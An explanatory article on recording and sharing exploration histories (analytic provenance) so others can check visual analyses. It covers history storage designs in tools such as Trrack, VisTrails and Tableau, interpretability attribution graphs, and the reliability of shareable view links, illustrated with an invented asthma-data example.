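# Recording and sharing exploration histories so that others can check a visual analysis

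## Why a finding made by exploring is hard to check

Visual analysis is the study of data through an interactive display, which a person filters, zooms and rearranges until a pattern shows. An exploration history is the record of the views, actions and notes that led the person to a conclusion. Visualization researchers usually call it analytic provenance. Xu, Ottley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Survey on the Analysis of User Interactions and Visualization Provenance* that the word provenance often refers to a work of art's ownership history, and computer scientists extended it to cover the process behind a result as well as its origin.

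An invented example shows what is lost without such a record. A public-health analyst has yearly data for 240 districts on asthma admissions per 10,000 residents, average income and fine particles in the air. She loads the data into a display that pairs a scatterplot with a map, and hides every district with fewer than 5,000 residents. She plots admissions against income for 2022, sees no pattern, and tries 2023. Then she goes back, replaces income with particle levels, switches to 2024 and zooms in. A cluster of points appears at the upper right. She drags a rectangle around it, which selects 14 districts, and the map shows 11 of them along the northern motorway. After an hour of exploring, she publishes a screenshot of the map, captioned "Asthma admissions cluster along the motorway".

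The screenshot shows 14 coloured districts. A reader cannot tell from it that a filter removed the small districts, where the edges of the rectangle were, or how close a fifteenth district came to falling inside. The reader also cannot tell that 2024 was the third year she tried, or that she looked at income first. The screenshot does not include the table either. Yet Franke, Reina and Koch (2023) observe in *Toward Reproducible Visual Analysis Results* that people often share only images, videos or documents like this one.

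### State, action and history

The interface state is the full set of settings (filters, selections, layout, open panels) that together determine what a display shows at one moment, given the data. An action is one user step that turns one interface state into the next. If s₀ is the display as it first opened and a₁, a₂ and so on are the analyst's actions, her hour has the form

s₀ → (a₁) → s₁ → (a₂) → s₂ → … → (aₙ) → sₙ

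The exploration history is this whole chain, with any notes she attached to it. The screenshot shows only sₙ. When she went back from the income plot and tried another direction, the chain forked, so a complete history is a tree that includes the abandoned branch.

An analyst who works in a programming language leaves much of this record without trying. The filter is a line of code, something like `population >= 5000`, and anyone who has the file can read the line, change the number and run everything again. The Visualization Design Lab (2020), in *Introducing Trrack*, drew this contrast when it announced a library that adds recording to web-based displays: with a script it is easy to see how someone got to a result, whereas the sequence of filters and selections in a visual session typically disappears when the session ends. The library does not recover all of it automatically. A developer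 has to declare which variables make up the state, and a setting that the developer leaves out never enters the history. (How software stores the states and actions is a separate matter, with trade-offs of its own.)

Gadhave, Cutler and Lex (2022), in *Reusing Interactive Analysis Workflows*, give the usual reasons for not simply writing scripts instead: scripts require programming skill, they are hard to write, and they give up what people can notice by looking at a picture, which is how the analyst found her knot of points. Code is also an imperfect record. She could have deleted the income plot from a script before sharing it. Koop (2023), in *When Provenance Aids and Complicates Reproducibility Judgments*, describes a chart that looks quite different on a second person's machine, even with the same code and plotting library version, because that person's default font, colours and axis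 limits differ and nobody had recorded the original defaults.

### Five types of provenance

A recording tool may keep some parts of the analyst's work and miss others, so it helps to have names for the parts. Ragan, Endert and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, reviewed 50 papers and sorted what researchers meant by provenance into five types. The types overlap, and it is hard to capture one without capturing some of another.

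| Type | What it is a history of | In the asthma example | How a tool can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Changes to the data and movement of it, including the computing environment | Which release of the admissions register she loaded; how she merged it with population figures; the removal of small districts | Largely from logs, though versions and copies are hard to follow |
| Visualization | Views and their states | The income plot, the particle plot, the map with 14 districts highlighted | By saving an image, or the settings needed to redraw the view |
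| Interaction | The user's actions and commands | Setting the filter, changing the year, dragging the rectangle, going back | From logs |
| Insight | Hypotheses and findings | "Income makes no difference"; "11 of the 14 lie along the motorway" | Usually only if she writes it down or says it aloud |
| Rationale | Reasons and intentions | Why 5,000 residents; why 2024 | In part, from notes and by inference from logs |

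A sceptical reader most needs help with the bottom two rows. For example, the analyst may have chosen the cut-off of 5,000 residents because a handful of admissions can double the rate in a tiny district, which is a good reason. Or she may have tried 2,000 first and found that the cluster of points disappeared. A log would show one filter setting in the first case and two in the second, but it would not record her reason in either case.

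A complete record of reasoning is probably impossible. Ragan and colleagues note that analysts reason continuously but have insights only occasionally, and that an analyst who had to keep explaining herself would get less analysis done. However, they cite a study by Dou and others in which people recovered much of an analyst's reasoning from logs alone. They report anecdotally that such inference works best when a session follows a normal course, and that notes matter most where it departs from one. This is a problem for anyone checking a surprising finding, who will likely want those departures explained.

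Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research*, similarly describe existing provenance tools as records of what happened and when. They focus on the design of visualization tools, which they think depends so much on judgement and circumstance that nobody could repeat it. They ask instead for traceability, meaning enough annotated material for a reader to follow how a conclusion came about and judge whether it is plausible. Someone else could repeat the asthma analysis, however, because the table still exists, and only following her reasoning is a weaker check than going back to the data.

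### Restoring, replaying, reproducing, replicating

Suppose the analyst did keep a history and sends it to a colleague. The colleague might be able to do four things with it, but being able to do one does not mean he can do the next.

Restoring an analysis means bringing back one saved view. For example, a reader might open the file and see the same map with the same 14 districts. If the file holds only the final state, the reader can't rerun the analysis, because the file contains no steps.

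To replay is to run the recorded steps again, on the same data or on changed data. With a full list of steps he can replay the hour on the original table and watch the knot of points appear. On next year's table the trouble starts at the rectangle, and what happens there depends on how the tool stored the selection. Gadhave and colleagues distinguish three ways:

- The tool stored the identifiers of the 14 districts. Replay selects the same 14, even if three more districts have since moved into the knot.
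- The tool stored the limits of the rectangle. Replay picks up the three newcomers but loses any district that has drifted outside.
- The tool stored a pattern, such as "the cluster around this point". Replay runs the cluster-finding algorithm again and can follow the cluster to a new position.

Even with the third kind of selection, they want a person to review each replayed step, because the data may have changed so much that the old analysis no longer makes sense.

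Reproducing a finding means reaching the same conclusion from the same data and the same record. Even a flawless replay can end in disagreement. For example, the colleague might see exactly what the analyst saw, notice that a dozen other districts along the motorway have ordinary admission rates, and reject the caption. Koop makes the general point that people can draw different conclusions from identical visualizations and the same conclusion from different ones.

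Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with new data or new methods. The colleague might accept the caption for 2024 but find no cluster in the 2025 admissions or in a neighbouring country's. Even though the history was accurate and the reading of it was fair, the pattern may have been a coincidence of one year, which is a danger for anyone who tries several plots and keeps the best.

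These four do not strictly build on one another. The colleague could fit a regression to the table and confirm the link with the motorway without restoring any views. The colleague could also reach the same map by another route, because, as Koop notes, different sequences of actions can produce the same picture, and some actions can be reordered without affecting the result. Comparing pictures by eye is also risky, because small changes are easy to miss. One of Koop's examples is a chart that has lost a single data point but looks the same as the original at a glance. A record of the data source should expose the change.

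Researchers use "reproducible" and "replication" in different ways. A 2019 report from the US National Academies calls a result reproducible when a second researcher can recompute it from the same data, code and methods, and uses "replication" when the data are independently obtained. Fekete and Freire (2020), in *Exploring Reproducibility in Visualization*, summarised that report for their own field, after a panel on the subject at its 2019 conference, and added recommendations. Franke and colleagues, citing them, shorten the two ideas to "same output for same input" and "consistent results for different input". The output is clear when it is a table of numbers, but with an interactive display it might be the picture or what someone concluded from it. Koop argues that the purpose of a visualization is to communicate something to a viewer, whatever the exact pixels. This is a good reason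 to keep "reproduce" for conclusions and to use "restore" and "replay" for pictures. Older papers need some care because they may use the terms differently. Ragan and colleagues, for example, use "replication" for repeating a previous analysis to verify it.

### Attribution graphs

The same difficulty now arises in research on language models, where people explore the inside of the model. A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may answer "Austin", and a researcher may want to know whether it worked out "Texas" on the way. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate the model's MLP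 layers, which process each token position separately. The transcoder does this with features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Only a small share of features are active at once. An attribution graph is a directed graph of how the input tokens and features contributed to the prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from a source s to a target feature t has the weight A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is how active the source is and w is how strongly it feeds the target. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, but only because the method freezes the model's attention, which moves information between token positions, at the values it took on that prompt.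 The graph therefore shows what information attention moved but not why attention moved it. Some newer graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for generating and viewing them, add nodes for attention.

A researcher still has to interpret the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the least influential nodes and edges. It cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but Ameisen and colleagues report that hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. So the researcher opens nodes in an interactive display, reads the text passages that activate each feature, picks out the features that seem to matter, and groups related ones into a supernode with a label such as "Texas". The grouping depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes an acronym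 for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They merged the three because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), who use a language model to do the grouping in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate it by another method in *ADAG*. They observe that even after someone has found and verified a circuit, the part of the model's computation that matters for an output, they still have to work out what each node in it does, which earlier work did by ad hoc human inspection.

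The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt might have a handful of labelled boxes leading from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Like the asthma map, it shows only the end of an exploration. A reader who has only the diagram does not know which nodes the researcher opened and passed over, or why two features went into one box. More than one laboratory now works with such graphs, and *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) brings together replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. A reader with access to the model can suppress the "Texas" features and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely. The asthma analyst's colleague has no equivalent test, because nobody can remove a motorway to see how admissions change.

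## How software records an exploration

The asthma analyst lost an hour of work because her display kept only its current state. To keep a history, a program has to record what she does. Its developers have to decide what each entry contains, how the entries connect, and how much a person must do before the program adds a new one. In *Graphical Histories for Visualization* (2008), Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues examined these decisions by comparing earlier history tools, from drawing programs to web browsers. They then designed a history for Tableau, a commercial program for charting databases.

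### What goes into an entry

The most compact way to record a step is to store the action itself. A program might store "set the minimum population to 5,000" as a command, with one procedure that carries it out and another that reverses it. To return to an old view, the program reverses the later commands one at a time, or it goes back to the first view and runs the commands again. Reaching a distant view this way takes a while. Every command also needs a working inverse, which may require extra information. For example, the program can't reverse the population filter unless it also kept the previous minimum.

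To delete an old action, the program has to roll back to the point before it and re-apply the later actions, some of which may depend on the deleted one. If the analyst deletes her population filter, the particle plot again shows all 240 districts, and her rectangle may select a few tiny ones. If she deletes the particle plot, the rectangle has nothing to select from, and the program needs a rule for such cases. The same process lets a user revise one past decision and rerun the later steps, which Heer and colleagues call selective undo. A colleague who doubted the 5,000 cut-off could use it to try a different number.

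A program can instead store the whole interface state after every action. It can then load any old view directly, without needing an inverse for each action. The history takes up more space, because each entry repeats all the settings that stayed the same. Deleting an entry is simple because the others stay as they were, but this also means that a sceptic can't delete an entry to see how its action affected later views. If the analyst deletes the view in which she first hid the small districts, every later view still hides them.

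Drawing programs mostly store actions, because a full state would include the whole drawing, while browsers store states as web addresses. Heer and colleagues found both approaches among visualization tools. They also point out that different filters can leave the same data on the screen. For example, a minimum of 4,900 residents and a minimum of 5,000 give the same map if no district has a population between the two. A program therefore needs to store which districts it showed, as well as the settings, to detect that an analyst has returned to the same view.

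Hybrid tools store both actions and states. A program that logs actions can occasionally save a full state as a checkpoint from which to re-run later actions. *Enhancing Web-based Analytics Applications through Provenance* (Camisetty, Chandurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents SIMProv, a hybrid JavaScript library that mainly stores actions. Deleting an action from a log with checkpoints also means rebuilding the later checkpoints. A hybrid can instead store states and label each with the action that led to it. Deleting an entry then leaves the other states intact but creates a gap in the list of actions.

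A fourth approach is to store differences. *Trrack* (Cutler, Gadhave and Lex, 2020) describes a library that occasionally saves a full state and, for each step in between, saves only the settings that differ from the last full state. To show an old view, the library loads that full state and overwrites the settings that changed. A program could delete an in-between entry without harming the others, but it could not delete a full state until it had rewritten the entries that depend on it.

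### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an analyst performs 350 actions, the median per user in the Tableau logs that Heer and colleagues collected. The other numbers in this example are invented. A full state takes up 20 kilobytes, and a record of one action or one changed setting takes up 0.2 kilobytes. Running an action takes 50 milliseconds. Programs that save occasional full states do so at the start and after every 25 steps. Each step changes a setting that no other step has changed since the last full state, which is the worst case for storing differences. A colleague opens the file and goes straight to step 349.

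| Stored | Size | Work to show step 349 | Deleting an old step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 90 kB | Run 349 actions, about 17 seconds | Re-apply all later actions |
| Full states | 7,020 kB | Load one state | No effect on other steps |
| Actions with checkpoints | 370 kB | Load one state, run 24 actions, 1.2 seconds | Re-apply later actions, rebuild later checkpoints |
| Differences from the last full state | 1,140 kB | Load one state, apply one set of differences | No effect, unless the step holds a full state |

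The differences take more room than one might expect because each entry repeats the changes made since the last full state. Cutler and colleagues describe this method in their fuller account, but the Visualization Design Lab's announcement of Trrack described the differences as relative to the previous node. That would shrink the file to about 370 kB, but the program would have to apply 24 sets of differences in a row.

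A modern laptop can easily handle seven megabytes, so storing full states may well be sensible for a display with few settings. Size becomes a problem when a state includes something large, such as a list of 100,000 selected points.

None of these figures includes the data. In Heer and colleagues' design, the database stays outside the history by default, so when someone updates the admissions data, the old views change too. A user who wants a fixed record has to save an extract of the data. *SIMProv* (Camisetty, 2017) concerns streaming data, where the table may grow between steps.

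### Stack, timeline or tree

The program also has to arrange its entries. Here is a shortened version of the asthma session, starting from the display as it opened (s₀):

1. The analyst hides the small districts (s₁).
2. She plots admissions against income for 2022 (s₂).
3. She switches to 2023 (s₃), sees nothing, and presses undo twice, which returns her to s₁.
4. She plots admissions against particle levels for 2024 (s₄).
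5. She drags a rectangle around the cluster (s₅).

| Arrangement | What the history holds at the end |
|---|---|
| Stack | s₀ → s₁ → s₄ → s₅ |
| Timeline | s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ |
| Tree | s₀ → s₁, which splits into s₂ → s₃ and s₄ → s₅ |

With a stack, each press of undo moves a step from the undo stack to a redo stack, and the analyst can go forward again until she does something new. When she makes the particle plot, the program empties the redo stack, which removes both income plots and the evidence that she tried another explanation first. Tableau worked this way before the redesign. Cutler and colleagues note that libraries such as Redux, which many web developers use to manage state, also permanently lose the abandoned path when they provide undo, and most implementations limit how many past states they keep.

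A timeline keeps all six states in order, but unless it also logs the two undos, the particle plot seems to follow from the 2023 income plot. This is harmless here because step 4 replaces both the variable and the year. If step 3 had instead been a second filter that hid the coastal districts, someone who replayed steps 1 to 5 in order would still have that filter on at the end and would get a map the analyst never saw.

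A history tree attaches each new step to the view from which the analyst took it. The path from s₀ to s₅ passes only through s₁ and s₄, so replaying it gives the right map, and the income plots remain on a separate branch. The tree's shape does not show which branch came first, so the program also needs timestamps. A tree may also miss return visits. When a Trrack user clicks an old node, the library changes the current node and adds nothing, so the tree would look the same whether the analyst looked at the income plot once or went back to it five times.

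### How much counts as one step

Gadhave (2024), in a thesis on recording and reusing interactions, cites a scheme by Gotz and Zhou that divides analysts' activity into four levels. In the asthma example they might be:

- task: find out what goes with high asthma admissions
- subtask: compare admissions with particle levels
- action: select the districts inside a rectangle
- event: press the mouse button at pixel (412, 188)

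Mouse and keyboard events are the easiest to log, but Gadhave considers a series of them neither reusable, reproducible, nor readable by a person. A click at pixel (412, 188) may land on a different district if the colleague's window is wider. An entry such as "select districts with particles above 14 and admissions above 25" avoids this, but a developer has to define it. Tasks and subtasks are mostly in the analyst's head, and a program can only approximate them by grouping actions.

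Even at the level of actions, it can be hard to decide what to record. If the analyst drags the population slider from 2,000 to 5,000, it passes through every value in between. Recording each value fills the history with steps nobody intended, but recording only the final one misses a pause at 3,000, where she may have watched the cluster break up.

Attribution graphs raise the same difficulty. Opening a feature to read the passages that activate it doesn't change the finished diagram, so a developer might reasonably leave this step out of the history. But a reader who suspects that the analyst read selectively would need to see it.

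### VisTrails: a tree of changes

VisTrails, a system from the University of Utah, records changes to a workflow, a diagram of connected processing modules. One module might read a file, another extract a column, and another draw a scatterplot. *Managing Rapidly-Evolving Scientific Workflows* (Freire, Silva and colleagues, 2006) uses radiation treatment planning to show why such a record is needed. A specialist who turned a patient's scans into images tracked the variations with written notes and file names, and one patient could easily require a few hundred files.

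Instead of saving each version of the workflow, VisTrails saves a tree in which each node stands for a version and each edge for the change that produced it. A change may add, delete or replace a module, connect two modules, or set a parameter. To rebuild a version, the system applies all the changes on the path from the root, which Freire and colleagues write as

f = xₙ ∘ xₙ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ x₁ ∘ ∅

Here ∅ is the empty workflow, x₁ is the first change, and the formula reads from right to left. For the asthma analysis, x₁ might add a module that reads the table, x₂ might add a filter, and x₃ might set the filter's minimum to 5,000.

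A history of changes makes versions easy to compare. *VisTrails*, a later account of the system's architecture by Freire, Koop and colleagues, explains that the program can invert every change and so find a sequence that leads from any version to any other. It then cancels changes that have no net effect, such as adding a module and later removing it. A colleague comparing the published asthma plot with the abandoned income plot would see only two differences, the variable and the year.

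The system can also apply the same change with several different values. In the radiation example, the specialist varied the size of the scan's volume elements from 1.25 to 3.5 in four steps, and VisTrails showed the four images side by side. The asthma analyst's colleague could vary the population minimum in the same way and see at which values the cluster still appears. This would test the cut-off better than replaying the analyst's steps unchanged.

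VisTrails never deletes or alters a node in its version tree. Freire and colleagues chose this mainly for collaboration, since two people can work on separate copies and merge them later, as programmers do with version control. It also helps a sceptical reader, because the analyst can't delete her failed attempts. She can name the versions she cares about and display only those, but the tree marks each edge that hides unnamed versions, and the reader can display them again. Even a software upgrade adds a new version to the tree, because the upgraded module might produce a different result.

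The system's developers tied the history to its data more closely than most developers do. They wrote an add-on that keeps the data under version control and stores an identifier and version number in the history. They explain that storing a file's location is not enough, because someone may rename or edit the file. A hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows that the data may have changed but does not help anyone find the original.

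This depends on the analyst building a workflow. Gadhave sees explicit workflows as easy to reuse but poorly suited to free exploration. VisTrails tracks only changes to the workflow, not the full state of the program, so someone who turns a three-dimensional image to a better angle, for example, has to save the camera position back to the workflow. Freire and colleagues admit that few users had seen anything like a version tree before and that they took a while to get comfortable with it.

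### The Tableau prototype: a shorter history

In Tableau, a user drags data fields onto "shelves" for position, colour, shape and size. The program translates the arrangement into a statement in a language called VizQL. The statement specifies both the database query and the look of the chart, so it serves as a compact record of the full state. Heer and colleagues stored each statement with the action that led to it, and sorted the actions into five classes: shelf changes, data changes (such as deriving a new field), analysis (filtering and sorting), worksheet commands and formatting. The program uses the statements to restore views and the actions to write captions.

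The user sees a strip of captioned thumbnails along the bottom of the window. Each is 120 pixels square, a size at which people in an earlier study could recognise about 80% of the web pages they had visited. Clicking a thumbnail restores its view, and a new action from there starts a branch.

Such a strip soon grows too long, so the prototype merges related actions into one thumbnail. It merges runs of formatting, filters or sorts less than 30 seconds apart, and shelf changes less than 5 seconds apart. Undo removes the last thumbnail and redo restores it, but if the user does something new instead of redoing, the program permanently discards the undone states. A bookmark or a note on a view protects it, along with the earlier states on its branch.

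To estimate the savings, Heer and colleagues applied these rules to logs from 36 people, nine of them Tableau employees. Of 17,401 actions that would each have produced a thumbnail, the rules removed or merged 10,740, or 61.7%:

| Rule | Thumbnails saved | Share of all 17,401 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging shelf changes | 4,228 | 24.3% |
| Merging formatting | 4,139 | 23.8% |
| Merging filters and sorts | 1,432 | 8.2% |
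| Treating undo as deletion | 941 | 5.4% |

The people in the logs used a version of Tableau without the thumbnail strip, and they might have worked differently with one.

Much of this shortening does no harm to someone checking a conclusion, who doesn't need a dozen thumbnails of a column getting wider. The undo rule is harder to justify. Heer and colleagues defend it by noting that the logs held 1,023 undos and only 82 redos, so people rarely returned to what they had undone. But this only shows that the analyst had no further use for those views. In the asthma session, pressing undo twice and then making the particle plot would erase the income plots, whereas clicking the thumbnail of s₁ would preserve them. What a reader could learn about the failed hypothesis would depend on which method the analyst happened to use. The rule also saves little, since the merging rules alone would have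 shortened the history by about 56%.

Merging filters carries a milder risk. If the analyst set the minimum to 2,000 and changed it to 5,000 twenty seconds later, the strip would show only one filter step. The program still stores both settings, and undo steps back through them one by one, but a reader who only looks at the strip would miss the first attempt.

### Trrack: differences and passing actions

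Trrack works with web-based displays that have no workflow behind them. When the user changes a filter, the application does not redraw itself directly. It passes an action to Trrack, which works out the new state, adds a node to the tree and calls the functions that redraw whatever has changed. Developers call these functions observers. If the user presses undo or clicks an old node, Trrack switches to that node's state and calls the same observers. Because the same code draws new views and old ones, a restored view should match the original as long as the state is complete. (The library can also put the current state into a link.)

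Trrack counts the settings that differ from the last full state it stored, and stores a new full state when the count passes a threshold. Suppose that a display has 40 settings and the threshold is 20. An entry may hold up to 20 changed settings, but the step that changes a 21st stores the full state, and the count starts again. Without a threshold, the differences could grow as large as the full state and save no space. Developers can also require a full state for a particular action. Cutler and colleagues regard the best frequency for storing full states as an open question. Trrack's *Usage* documentation page recommends a state with few nested settings, which keeps the differences small.

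Some actions are worth logging but would be a nuisance to undo. Cutler and colleagues give the example of hovering, when a display highlights the item under the pointer. A developer can label such actions ephemeral. Trrack then stores them, but undo and redo skip them, and the companion library that draws the tree collapses them into groups. Researchers studying how people use a display can therefore analyze the same history that users rely on for undo and redo. Cutler's group used Trrack to record a crowdsourced study of network visualizations, and built a display from which they could open individual participants' sessions.

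The label depends on the developer's guess about what matters. In the to-do list that the Visualization Design Lab uses to demonstrate the library, selecting an item is ephemeral and adding one is not. In the asthma analysis, however, the whole finding was a selection. Developers must declare actions as well as settings, because the library updates its tree only in response to registered actions, according to the *Action Registry* page of Trrack's documentation.

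Cutler and colleagues compare their library, Trrack, with SIMProv. They argue that jumping between distant steps is slow when a log consists mainly of actions, and that the exported files refer to function names that mean little outside the original application. A file of states instead lists settings that a person can read years later. SIMProv also requires more work from developers, who must write forward and inverse versions of each change as well as rules for checkpoints. These points are reasonable, but Cutler and colleagues built a competing library and report no timings. Developers also have less need to choose between the two approaches than they did in 2020, because version 2 of Trrack lets them mix state-based and action-based tracking.

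Trrack is weaker at handling changes to the data. If the analyst rescales the admissions figures, she creates a new table, which the developer has to store either in the node, making the history very large, or in a separate file, whose link to the history breaks easily. By default, Trrack keeps the tree only in memory, so a developer who wants to save it has to export it or connect a database.

### Histories inside the controls

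A tree or a strip of thumbnails takes up screen space and draws attention away from the data. ProvenanceWidgets, a JavaScript library from 2024, instead draws the record over the controls, showing how often and how recently the user has operated each slider, dropdown or checkbox. A reader of the asthma display might see how many times the analyst had moved the population slider.

The library treats each control separately, so it does not show whether she moved the slider before or after she changed the year. *SuperProvenanceWidgets* (Verma, Odak and Narechania, 2026) extends the library with a panel that covers all the controls together. An overview gives each control a coloured box that grows with use, while an unused control keeps an empty outline. This helps a colleague check what the analyst never tried. If the display had a filter for age group and its box were empty, the colleague would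 know that she had not looked at children and adults separately.

The panel also has a timeline with one row per control and a coloured bar for each interaction. The user can click a bar to restore the controls to their state at that time. Verma and colleagues first considered a flow diagram with bands between controls, which showed popular combinations well but hid the exact timing and made it hard to recover a past state. They acknowledge that hundreds of rapid interactions would clutter the timeline.

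This record is narrower than a history of the whole display because the built-in tracking covers only standard controls. A developer would have to write extra code to capture a rectangle dragged across a scatterplot. Verma and colleagues demonstrate the library through invented scenarios and have yet to run user studies. Like Trrack, the library keeps its record in memory unless the developer arranges to save it.

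## Links that restore a view, and what breaks them

The easiest way to share part of an exploration history is to send a link. If the application writes its interface state into the web address, a colleague can open the address and see the same map without importing a file or knowing which filters to set. But a link normally holds only one state, and it relies on data and software that other people may change after the analyst sends the link.

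### From address to view

Trrack, a library described by Cutler and colleagues, encodes the application's state whenever it changes and adds it to the page's address. The analyst copies the address from her browser and emails it to a colleague. When the colleague's browser loads the page, the library decodes the state and returns it to the application, which draws the view. The address does not include the history tree, which contains the abandoned income plots.

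An address for the published asthma map might look like this (the site and its fields are invented):

`https://health.example/asthma#v=2&data=2025-03&x=pm25&y=admissions&year=2024&minpop=5000&sel=14:22,25:60&map=on`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `health.example/asthma` | The server, and the application that will read the rest |
| `v=2` | Version of the address format |
| `data=2025-03` | The March 2025 release of the admissions table |
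| `x=pm25`, `y=admissions` | The scatterplot's axes: fine particles, and admissions per 10,000 residents |
| `year=2024` | The year on display |
| `minpop=5000` | Hide districts with fewer than 5,000 residents |
| `sel=14:22,25:60` | Select districts with particle levels from 14 to 22 and admissions from 25 to 60 |
| `map=on` | Show the map beside the scatterplot |

A reader who gets this link instead of a screenshot can see the filter and the edges of the rectangle, and can change 5000 to 2000 to see whether the cluster remains. The address doesn't record the map's colours, so if a developer later changes the default, the old link will open a map that looks different. Some programs leave settings out on purpose. JBrowse, a web-based genome viewer, can draw a line down the centre of the view, but it treats this as a personal preference and never saves it with the session. Whether the recipient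 sees the line depends on the setting last used in their own browser.

Browsers do not send the fragment, the part of an address after the # sign, to the server. This allows longer states, according to JBrowse's *URL query parameter API*, because a server rejects a request whose address is too long. Parameters after a question mark do go to the server. If someone names a data configuration after the question mark but puts the session in the fragment, JBrowse ignores the named configuration and loads its default one.

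Links in scientific viewers can be much harder to read than the invented one. siibra-explorer is a web viewer for brain atlases. Its *URL encoding* lists the fields in a link, including the atlas, the coordinate system, the parcellation (a division of the brain into regions), the selected region and the camera position. The viewer packs the camera's numbers into strings of letters and digits. It stores the region as a hash of its name, which nobody can turn back into the name, so a link would probably lose its region if a later release renamed that region. Neuronpedia's links to attribution graphs also contain settings, in their own set of fields.

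### State in the link or on a server

A link that contains the whole state soon becomes long. Neuroglancer is a web viewer for large three-dimensional images, such as electron-microscope scans of brain tissue. In *Deep Dive*, a tutorial for the neuron-analysis package CRANTpy, a simple Neuroglancer link to some example cells is 2,053 characters long. Long links are also easy to damage. The *Sharing* page for Interactive Atlas Viewer, since renamed siibra-explorer, warned users that automatic formatting in emails often broke the viewer's full addresses.

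The alternative is to store the state on a server and send a short link that contains only a name or number. MICrONS Explorer's *NGLui*, a tutorial for a public dataset of neurons, demonstrates this in Neuroglancer. When a user presses the Share button, the viewer uploads the state as text and gets back a lookup number, which becomes part of the link. The state in the tutorial's example holds 5,277 annotations, far too many to fit in a web address.

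| | State in the link | State on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Grows with the state | Short, however large the state |
| Readability | A person can read the settings, unless the program packs them | The link shows only a name or number |
| Expiry | None of its own | The host decides |
| Privacy | Anyone who has the link has the settings | Depends on the host's access rules and encryption |
| Later changes | The sender cannot change a link she has sent | On some hosts, the owner can replace or delete the state |
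| What it depends on | The application and the data | The application, the data and the server that holds the state |

Expiry rules differ widely. According to siibra-explorer's *Storing and Sharing 3D Views*, short links made by logged-in users do not expire, but anonymous ones expire after 72 hours. An anonymous short link in a manuscript would probably expire before a reviewer opened it. The UCSC Genome Browser used to remove saved sessions after four months but no longer does. Its developers still advise users to keep local backups, because the site is not a data storage service. Even in a saved session, results from BLAT, one of the browser's search tools, last only about 48 hours unless the user converts them into a permanent track. These rules affect peer review because the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* requires authors to submit a session link so that reviewers can see their data.

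A server also lets people change the view behind a link. Fileglancer's *Neuroglancer Short Links* presents this as a benefit for researchers at the Janelia research campus. The owner can edit the saved state, and everyone who has the old link sees the new view. This suits a team that wants the latest version, but it makes the link a poor citation. If the asthma analyst moved her rectangle after publishing, readers would see the new selection under the old caption. A date may not reveal the change. In the UCSC browser, overwriting a session with a new one of the same name leaves the creation date in the session menu unchanged.

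JBrowse lets people share a session through a server whose administrators cannot read it. The sender's browser generates a random key, encrypts the session with it, and uploads the result under a hash of the key. The sender then shares a short link that contains the key. The recipient's browser hashes the key, uses the hash to fetch the encrypted session, and decrypts it with the key. Anyone else who gets the link can do the same.

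JBrowse's developers describe only its long links as reproducible, meaning that the same view and configuration always produce the same long link. For short links, each click on the Share button makes a new key, even if the view and configuration haven't changed. Two colleagues could therefore compare long links to check that they have the same settings.

Both kinds of link depend on a host. Fileglancer's links work only on Janelia's internal network. According to AnnotationFrameworkClient's *JSON Neuroglancer State Service*, users of another Neuroglancer state server have no easy way to search for states they uploaded, so someone who loses a state's number has in effect lost the view. Even a link that contains the whole state must include the address of the machine that runs the application. Cutler and colleagues' paper links to a saved state at a numerical server address, and that link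 would stop working if they moved the application to another machine.

The address in a browser's address bar does not always restore the view for someone else. Once JBrowse 2 has loaded a session, the address points to a copy in that browser's own storage. According to WormBase's *JBrowse 2* (2023), anyone else who opens this address gets an error, so the sender has to use the Share button. In JBrowse 1, the address included the main view, so users could copy it from the address bar.

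### What the link refers to

A link stores references, such as the name of a data release or the code of a district, but does not preserve what they refer to. If a JBrowse user adds a file from her own hard drive, the link includes the file's display settings but not the file itself. The recipient sees an error message until she sends him the file separately and he loads it. The data may also be at an address that works only for a limited time. When that address expires, saved sessions and share links that use it stop working too, according to JBrowse's *Authentication* page.

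These failures are at least obvious. Suppose instead that the asthma address had no `data` field and the application always loaded the latest table. In June the health service corrects some admission figures. When the colleague opens the link, he finds the right filter and rectangle but only 12 selected districts, and he can't tell whether the analyst miscounted or the table changed.

Links can also break when identifiers change. A JBrowse session refers to each displayed row of data by an identifier, so if an administrator regenerates the site's configuration with different identifiers, neither long nor short links can restore those rows. The problem is harder to avoid in connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections. Software divides the images into cells, and people correct the results by merging fragments or splitting cells that were wrongly joined. According to *CAVE*, a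 paper on a system for managing such data, every correction in a large dataset changes the cell identities of millions of voxels (volume elements) and thousands of annotations, so a saved list of cell identifiers may soon be out of date. The CRANTpy tutorial therefore updates its identifiers before building a link, which gives a current view but does not restore an old one.

A link or analysis can restore an old view only if it names a version of the data and somebody keeps that version. CAVE lets researchers query the data as they stood at any time, even while corrections continue. *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition*, a study of connections between neurons, took all its data from a single snapshot called v183. The MICrONS tutorial also sets its data version, to 1926, for reproducibility. The field `data=2025-03` would let a link restore the old asthma map if the server still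 holds the March release.

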